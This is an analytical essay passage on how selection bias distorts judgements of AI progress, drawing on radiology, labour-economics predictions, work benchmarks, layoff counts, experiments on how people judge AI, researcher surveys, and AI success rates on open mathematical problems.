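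Part of the delay arose because operators were central to AT&T's business, so the company had to change its telephone numbers, equipment, billing and staffing to suit the machines. Most of the rest arose because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. Among *n* subscribers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 100 telephones has 4,950 and a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. Mechanical switching therefore saved a great deal of trouble in cities but hardly any in towns, where operators kept their jobs for decades after a machine could have done them.

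In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025 and that radiologists' average income was 48% higher than in 2015.

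Software for reading mammograms did improve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk, marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to a single radiologist. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

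A cut of that size would not necessarily reduce the number of radiologists, because reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which reading scans took up 36% of radiologists' time. If AI cut that time by 44% everywhere, the total work would fall by about 16%, and a 19% rise in demand would cancel the saving. The saving would probably be smaller in countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, because much of the Swedish saving came from dropping the second reader.

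Hinton's forecast was about reading images, and on that point it was much more accurate than the employment figures suggest. Radiology has since become the standard example for people who doubt that AI will replace workers, so it is as much a selected case now as it was in 2016.

### The limits economists expected

Many economists made the opposite mistake and underestimated machines. In 2003 Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers could replace people only in routine tasks, which a programmer can reduce to explicit rules. Other tasks depend on what Michael Polanyi, one of Turing's critics, called tacit knowledge. A good driver can't write down everything that driving involves, so on this view no programmer could tell a computer how to drive.

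Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, lists predictions of this kind that failed. The 2003 paper described driving as beyond the reach of automation, and a driverless car of sorts appeared two years later. In 2015 Autor gave the example of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that did so came out the same year. Susskind chose these cases because the predictions failed, and he doesn't count the predictions that held. Some of those he lists failed only in part. For example, the restaurant tablets on his list take orders and payments but don't carry plates.

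Defenders of the routine-task view replied that such tasks had been more routine than anyone realised. They argued that people follow hidden rules when they recognise a bird or judge a legal case, and that machine learning infers those rules from examples. On this account, the old principle that computers follow rules still holds, and they have only become better at discovering the rules people use.

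Susskind rejects this defence because the machines' rules often don't resemble ours. One system matched dermatologists at spotting skin cancer by comparing each picture with 129,450 earlier cases, and nothing suggests that doctors do the same. AlphaGo won its second game against Lee Sedol after playing a move that human experts had long considered terrible. Susskind concludes that economists should have asked whether a machine can find any procedure that works for a task, rather than whether people can explain how they do it. He calls tasks that have such a procedure "routinisable". His account explains the past failures well but helps less with forecasting, since it gives no way to tell whether a working procedure exists before someone finds it.

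Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, accepts that with AI, computers are no longer limited to routine tasks. He keeps only the method of dividing jobs into tasks and asking who or what does each. Computers can now learn things that they can't explain to us, a reversal he calls "Polanyi's revenge". He still expected people to keep a comparative advantage in hypothesis formation, among other things, because he assumed human-level general AI was decades away. AI's results in mathematics since then make that expectation look less safe. But people can have a comparative advantage even in a task that AI does better, if their disadvantage is smaller there than in other tasks.

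Scholl and Hanson's data suggest that the routine-task view was a fair description of past automation, since repetitive work in controlled settings was the most automated. The mistake was to treat this pattern as a limit on future automation.

### Tests that sample paid work

Some recent benchmarks also start from a list of jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It covers the nine sectors that contribute the most to US output. As Epoch AI explains, the designers took the highest-earning, predominantly digital occupations in each sector, which gave 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks. An expert compares a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which is which, so the test isn't limited to work that software can score.

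Choosing tasks by pay and economic output is better than choosing them by how difficult they are for current models. But the test covers only 44 of the roughly 790 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes, less than 6%, and it includes only digital work, which excludes most of what cleaners, nurses or electricians do. Within each occupation, it also favours work that can be described in a written brief. One task asks for a stage plan for a touring band, and the brief specifies every microphone and the angle of the drummer's loudspeaker. A technician on tour would have to find out these details, set up the equipment and deal with whatever broke.

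Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did best in GDPval's first results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. In later results, the top model scored about 74%. Because ties count towards the score, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60%, not 50%, if a fifth of the comparisons were ties.

The newest scores no longer compare models with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but the margins of error are too wide to separate them. The scale is anchored to a DeepSeek model fixed at 1600, which Claude Opus 5.5 should beat in about 82% of comparisons. The ratings show which models are better at this work,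 but not how close any of them is to a professional.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 projects from freelancers, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The index excludes work that requires dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring or project management. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as being at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent in the first results, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

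GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared about a month apart in the autumn of 2025. Both claimed to measure economically valuable work, yet the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The figures aren't directly comparable because the scoring rules differ, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in the work. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer and more often needed video, three-dimensional models or several kinds of file at once. Neither score was an estimate of the share of jobs that AI could do. The Remote Labor Index figure is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then.

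### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

News reports about AI and jobs often rely on a different record, the layoffs that employers blame on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). US employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month between 2023 and 2025, so the layoffs blamed on AI are about 0.3% of the total.

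This count includes a layoff only if the company gives AI as the reason, so it could be too high or too low. An executive who hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI is making the firm more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff or customers.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose AI eliminates 10,000 jobs every month for two years, and companies acknowledge AI as the cause of 5% of these losses in the first year and 30% in the second. The monthly count rises from 500 to 3,000, although AI's effect hasn't changed. As AI becomes a more acceptable or fashionable explanation for job losses, that alone will raise the count.

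The count also misses jobs that disappear without a layoff. Up to 40% of AT&T's operators left each year, and a company with that much turnover could halve its workforce in about 16 months by not hiring. The count also leaves out jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, more than all the layoffs in its count. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoff figure is a total of announcements over three and a half years and the construction figure is an estimate of how many extra people are working now.

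## Surveys and experiments on what people expect machines to find hard

Records of automation cover what machines have already done. Managers choosing whether to use an AI system, and workers wondering whether to retrain, have to guess which tasks it will be good at before those records exist. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on how people make these guesses. The researchers control which successes and failures each participant sees, which they cannot do when people learn about AI from the news.

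### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested the idea that people predict a machine's performance from what is hard for people. They call this human projection. In their model, people assume that a machine has a single level of ability, as a student might in mathematics, and that it struggles with the same tasks as a person. If a task's difficulty is *δ*<sub>H</sub> for people and *δ*<sub>A</sub> for AI, then

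$$\text{perceived difficulty for AI} = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

Here *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Projection changes what people learn from a single answer. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students correctly answer 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and weak students 80% and 10%. The table gives the chance that the student is strong after one answer.

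| | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 55% | 9% |
| Hard question | 86% | 31% |

Failing an easy question or passing a hard one is most informative about a student's ability. This isn't true of a machine whose errors are unrelated to how hard people find the questions. Suppose strong models got 90% of both easy and hard questions right, and weak models got 70%. If a model had a 50% chance of being strong, a correct answer to any question would raise that chance to 56%, and a wrong answer would lower it to 25%.

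Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for people, and did about as well on the questions people found hard as on the ones they found easy.

The researchers then paid 911 participants for accurate estimates of how likely ChatGPT was to have answered particular questions correctly. The estimates fell from around 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest. Participants expected too much of ChatGPT on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Another 222 participants made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply.

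Participants also revised an earlier estimate after seeing ChatGPT's answer to one more question. A success on a question that 87% of people got wrong raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% got wrong. Difficulty had a smaller effect after failures, in the direction the model predicts. A failure on an easy question lowered expectations by about five points more than a failure on a hard one.

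Most comparisons within a single field have found that questions harder for people are also somewhat harder for models, so it would be harsh to call these participants irrational. Someone who expected a moderate relationship was wrong about this version of ChatGPT on this test, but would have been right in many other comparisons.

The experiment also bears on the selection account of Moravec's paradox, which requires mismatches between human and machine difficulty to attract attention. Participants changed their minds most in response to such mismatches, when AI succeeded at tasks humans find hard or failed at tasks humans find easy. This makes it more plausible that people notice and repeat such cases, though Dreyfuss and Raux measured beliefs, not whether participants remembered or shared what they saw.

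### Whether feedback corrects the mistake

People who use a system every day might learn where it fails. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the grade-school and the high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The best policy was therefore to give grade-school problems to people and high-school problems to the AI.

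Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo. The others worked with a "black box" described in neutral language. After 60 rounds, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the Morgan group had also over-used the AI more than the black-box group. But the black-box group was no more likely to choose the best policy, apparently because many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people. The researchers told the second sample the school level of each problem.

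Some people clearly still had the wrong policy after feedback, but they had little evidence to learn from. If a participant gave 15 of the 30 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would get more right than the people about one time in six, by luck alone. The mistake also made little difference to the results. Over ten problems of each kind, the best policy would produce 14.4 successes on average, and using the AI for everything would produce 13.2. But luck can't easily explain why the Morgan group did worse, because both groups faced the same success rates. Every participant received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

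Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a person who projects completely would never settle on using AI for only one kind of task, because good results on hard problems would convince them that the AI must be better at easy ones too. More than half of the Morgan group did settle on using it for only one kind, so most people seem to project only partially.

Projection can also make people abandon a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The wrong answers were equally unhelpful, but some were easier to understand. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a person might misunderstand and explain where to install it, but would be unlikely to recommend a baby food. Among parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Only 3.3%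 of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use it, so the effect on use is much less certain.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people use a language model's right or wrong answer to one question to judge how well it will answer others. These generalisations were consistent enough for software to predict. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, participants in that study generalised from mathematics to physics but not from mathematics to literature.

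Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes are serious. In an invented example, an older model can answer 60 out of 100 questions, but people trust it with only 20, and it gets 19 right. A newer model can answer 80. People are impressed by its answers and trust it with 70, and it gets 62 right. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts ten, the older model scores 9 and the newer one scores −18. Users' experience is also a selected sample, because they see how a model performs only on the questions they chose to ask it.

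### Judgement after a success

Evidence for the AI effect, in which people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, has been mostly anecdotal. The psychologists Santoro and Monin published experiments on a version of it in 2023. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people in one study read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Readers of the AI article gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as personality, morality and relationships.

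This supports Larry Tesler's version of the AI effect, in which people define humanity by whatever machines can't do. It supports the popular version less strongly, because a person can decide that morality matters more to being human without deciding that chess was easy. Participants also gave their ratings immediately after reading a single article. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to AI advances and no longer feel a need to change how they think about being human.

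None of these experiments measures hindsight bias about a task's difficulty. To test for it directly, researchers could ask people how hard a task is for machines, tell a random half of them that a machine has now done it, and then ask everyone to recall their first answer. If those who heard the news recalled lower ratings than they had given, that would be hindsight bias. Written forecasts offer some protection against this bias because they record what people thought before they knew the result.

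### Public worry about jobs

Polls show widespread concern about AI and employment, but the share of people concerned depends on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares several surveys from 2023. In a Gallup poll, 75% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment. In the paper's own survey of AI researchers, 47% thought that near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless deserved substantial or extreme concern.

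Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think more extreme scenarios are less likely. This explanation fits the highest and lowest figures but not the two in the middle, since mass unemployment is surely worse than some jobs being replaced. The polls also differ in whether they ask what people expect or what concerns them.

A third of respondents in the Harris poll had tried AI, and they were generally less worried than the rest. Trying it may have reassured them, or people who were already relaxed about AI may have been more willing to try it. AI researchers, who have far more experience with it, were about as worried as the voters who had never used it.

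These polls cover jobs in general, not which jobs people think are under threat, so they can't show whether people worry about the right ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of 27 threatened occupations does cover particular jobs, but widely cited writers chose them, and the bureau compared the list with changes in employment, not with what AI can do.

A proper comparison would start from a full list of occupations and record, for each one, how often the public and the press name it as threatened and how much of its work AI can do or already does. It would also have to adjust for the occupation's size. The median occupation on the bureau's list had about 12 times as many workers as the median US occupation. If people name jobs that they or their friends do, they would name the larger occupation about 12 times as often even if both faced the same risk. The public's list would then contain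 mostly large occupations, and a small occupation could lose most of its work to AI without appearing on it.

### How the researcher surveys chose their milestones

Katja Grace's surveys ask AI researchers about specific milestones, including folding laundry, translating speech, winning at StarCraft and Angry Birds, and writing a bestselling novel. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers in 2016. Grace and her colleagues developed the questions by interviewing people who worked on machine learning.

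Interviews of this kind tend to produce problems that researchers are already working on. In 2016, respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of 39 at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. These figures suggest that the list favours tasks that were already close to feasible, but they don't prove it, because most human tasks might be that close even if the last few take much longer to automate.

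The later surveys kept the tasks from 2016, even those that machines had arguably mastered. This avoids a common distortion, because dropping solved tasks makes progress look slower. But respondents estimate how many years away each task is, and the method for combining their answers always produces a future date. A task that respondents in 2016 expected by 2021 would therefore get a later date in 2022 even if everyone agreed that machines could already do it. This may account for some of the apparent loss of optimism after 2016, when the expected dates became later for 15 of the 18 tasks and earlier for three.

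### Comparing the dates with events

Respondents in 2016 expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053. Chatbots were writing competent school essays by 2023, so that forecast was probably a few years too late. The forecast about trucks remains unsettled even though driverless trucks are already on the roads, because the survey's standard required machines to do all of a job better and more cheaply than a human worker.

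The later surveys define "feasible" in a way that makes it hard to show that a forecast was too early. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make a machine do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory tries. A machine that does the task shows that it was feasible, but the absence of one may only mean that nobody has made the effort.

Checking long-range forecasts early creates a similar problem. Suppose researchers predict that 20 tasks will become feasible in 2040, and their dates are right on average, with ten tasks arriving earlier and ten later. Anyone who checks in 2026 can find only forecasts that were too late, because no one can show that a forecast of 2040 was too early until that year has passed. This censoring would make well-judged forecasts look too cautious.

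Forecasts about mathematics were nevertheless badly wrong. In 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that over 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the seven.

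A panel of 339 specialists who make predictions every month was less wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance were the same each year, it would be about 6% a year over the 15 years, and the event happened within the first year.

### All tasks and all occupations

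Each survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
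| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet survey respondents put the date for every occupation two or three generations after the date for every task.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also describes this gap, but it presents the question about tasks using the wording of an older survey, which required machines only to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording would make the gap look reasonable, since doing most professions is easier than doing all of them. Grace's version was deliberately stricter and required machines to do every task.

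Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the order of the questions may be part of it. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. If *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>n</sub> are the dates for each occupation, then

$$T_{\text{all}} = \max(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

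The correct answer depends only on the last occupation to be automated, and these respondents had just thought about which one that might be. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured ordinary tasks. If so, the later date comes from people who considered the right case, though they may have overestimated how long it would take. Researchers could test this by asking some of the "every task" group to name the hardest task before giving a date.

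Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do "every task", and others gave the chance that machines could do so by particular years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

Who responds to expert surveys affects the forecasts less than critics suppose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that these surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey method reports that 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and they expected machines to master every task sooner. Their lower response rate therefore made the survey's forecast date slightly later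 than it would otherwise have been.

Selection could have more influence on how fast researchers think their own field is moving. In a 2016 survey, 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% said the reverse. The median respondent was six years into their career. People tend to join fields that are doing well and leave those that have stalled, so a survey of current authors may miss many who saw progress stop.

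The surveys also asked how far each researcher's area had come towards human level since they joined it. If an area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, a constant speed gives

$$\text{years remaining} = t \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

Someone who saw a quarter of the distance covered in six years would expect the rest to take another 18 at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection from these answers was 19 years. The calculation assumes that the pace since a researcher arrived is typical, so late interest can bias it.

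### Forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his and others' forecasts with the results and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark.

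| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

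Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees only a two-point rise will expect about two more points, which is much too low.

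Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the scenario's numerical measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Their original estimate depended on how they grouped the predictions. Averages across categories were between 58% and 66%, while the median for individual predictions was 84%. Todd also thinks his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now.

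### How much of the error comes from selection

Todd forecast AI's score on FrontierMath for a particular date, and before that date the score was already 62 points above his forecast. Selection can't explain this gap, because the forecast and the result were for the same test. No matter how its makers chose the problems, the whole gap is a mistake about how quickly AI would improve on them.

Selection can still affect the general conclusion that forecasters expected too little. Of Todd's five formal forecasts that have results or a clear direction so far, he counts two as much too low and three as within the range he had given. People who quote only FrontierMath leave out the better forecasts. Suppose scores beat the forecasts by 40 points on four benchmarks and match them on six others. The average error is 16 points. An article that mentions all four misses and one of the accurate forecasts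 would give an average of 32, and half of that would come from selection. The real share is unknown because it depends on all the forecasts people made, including those nobody has checked.

Forecasting questions often use AI benchmarks because the results are easy to score, and benchmark makers favour tasks on which models can show progress. Large forecasting errors on these questions are therefore good evidence about the pace of progress in mathematics and programming, but not in nursing or management.

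Underestimating the general pace of AI does not fully explain the error about mathematics either. In December 2024 researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous open problem, but it took 21 months, about a seventeenth of that time. In 2023 researchers expected machines to master every task in 24 years. If all of AI were moving 17 times as fast as they expected, machines would have done so in less than a year and a half, by early 2025, and they had not. Researchers must also have been wrong about where mathematics came in the order of tasks.

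People may have expected proving important new theorems to be hard for machines partly because very few humans can do it. But very few humans can write a bestselling novel, and researchers expected machines to do that much sooner. Todd estimated a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, because he thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having genuinely new ideas. That was a reasonable doubt in 2025, and many people were more certain than he was. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

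## Open mathematical problems: counting attempts and following fixed lists

Forecasters badly underestimated AI in mathematics, which is also the field where selection bias is easiest to measure. Mathematicians write down unsolved problems years or decades before anyone solves them, so a researcher can follow a whole list, including the problems that never make the news.

Success is also unusually easy to judge, because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians write a statement and its proof in the programming language Lean, precisely enough for a small program to verify every step. The main remaining risk is that the Lean version means something different from the original problem. For example, Paul Erdős's problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved part of it under one meaning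 and proved it under another, and that it is still open under a third.

Failures are harder to count because most people who fail to solve a problem publish nothing, but some public records now exist. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them already in Lean, for people to try with their own AI agents. It also keeps a "graveyard" of failed attempts, with the reason each one failed.

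### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the problems Erdős posed or popularised. In August 2026 it listed 652 as open. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the "more obscure" ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). He therefore expected from the start that many were open because they had been neglected.

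Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved". Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and their status changed only because someone had found or checked the old solution. For those problems, "open" had meant that nobody running or reading the site knew of the answer.

The early AI successes were largely on neglected problems from the list. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. They also write that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

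Adamczewski and Bloom make an exception for three problems, numbers 90, 146 and 183, which were famous and had already inspired many papers. They call the solutions to these three a watershed. Number 90 is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI system had disproved it.

In January 2026, before those results, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that the Erdős successes gave a distorted picture, because people announced AI's solutions but seldom its failures. A register compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which included failures, showed a success rate of 1% to 2%. On a list of 650 problems, a rate of 1.5% means about 640 failures and ten solutions, which are enough for several months of news if announced one at a time.

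Google DeepMind published a similar count early in the year. It had tried its Gemini system on about 700 conjectures marked "open" on Bloom's site and settled 13. Nine of those already had solutions in older papers, so only four solutions were new. Finding a forgotten proof is useful to mathematicians, but counting all 13 as new mathematics would more than triple the number of new solutions credited to the system.

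### What announcements leave out

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) says that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. Companies and users often fail to disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they paid for, how much human experts helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Tao adds that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be.

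Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that different models seldom attempt the same problems, so nobody can tell when models first became able to solve them. If a company first tries a problem in August and succeeds, the record will show an advance in August, even if an older model could have solved it in March.

Human help is especially hard to assess. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey of discovery records up to August 2026, quotes several AI developers who say their models made discoveries after very general prompts. It points out that such a prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

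On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. The company had used the model on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said that it spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. Without that number, readers can't calculate the model's success rate. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

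If each attempt costs *c* and a share *s* of attempts succeed, then

$$\text{cost per solution} = \frac{c}{s}$$

If each attempt costs $2,000 (*c*) and between 1% and 5% of attempts succeed (*s*), a solution costs between $40,000 and $200,000. That may still be cheap for a result that mathematicians had wanted for ten years. But the success rate is a guess, and without the real one, the announced cost could be too low by a factor of 20 or 100.

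OpenAI disclosed more on 6 October, when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that it also published statistics on the number of problems attempted, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, the total including failures was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each of the 372 results.

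Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the proofs were released with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. One of the most important results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a quarter of the region where they might have been. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so the average of three hours is weak evidence of how much work it took.

### Success rates and their denominators

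Some tests use problems that mathematicians have solved in private. First Proof, an independent project, collects ten research problems at a time from mathematicians who have never posted their solutions online. Experts then grade the AI systems' proofs without knowing which system wrote them. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems in the second batch received a passing grade for at least one of four systems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's score as six or seven, so even a count out of ten can depend on how strictly someone reads the grades.

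First Proof (2026) reports the results of the third batch, which five systems attempted in October. ProofCouncil, a program that calls GPT-6 Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, and running it on all ten cost $36. Each solved two more than it had in the second batch. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none.

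Google DeepMind ran a proof-search agent on 353 unsolved Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had written in Lean, and the agent resolved nine. Epoch AI has a separate set of 50 unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. According to the comment on Understanding AI, AI systems had solved three of the 50.

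| Problems | Date | System | Solved | Attempted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős conjectures marked "open" | Early 2026 | Google DeepMind's Gemini system | 4 new, plus 9 found in old papers | about 700 | 0.6% new |
| Erdős statements in Lean | 2026 | Google DeepMind's proof-search agent | 9 | 353 | 2.5% |
| First Proof, second batch | May–June 2026 | Any of four systems | 7 | 10 | 70% |
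| Epoch AI's problems with checkable answers | Mid-2026 | Any system | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | August 2026 or soon after | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | 2 | 68 | 3% |
| OpenAI's release | October 2026 | An internal OpenAI model | 372 | about 4,000 | 9% |
| First Proof, third batch | October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The models' abilities did not rise and fall like the success rates in the last column. The rows are roughly in date order, so a plot of that column would show a jump to 70%, a fall to 3% within a few months and then a recovery to 90%.

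The biggest difference is that every First Proof problem has a known solution, which guarantees that it is within reach of current methods. In the third batch, no solution was longer than 12 pages. An open problem may need a proof ten times as long or an idea that nobody has had, and some tasks may be impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI expects 10% to 40% of its checkable problems to have no solution of the required form. If so, systems had solved three of the 30 to 45 solvable problems, or 7% to 10%, rather than 6%.

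The rates also depend on what counts as a solution. OpenAI describes 63% of its 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers its rate from about 9% to 6%. The nine Lean statements in Google DeepMind's test came from seven Erdős problems, and the agent unambiguously settled only four of those problems. Several of the other statements were parts or variants of a problem.

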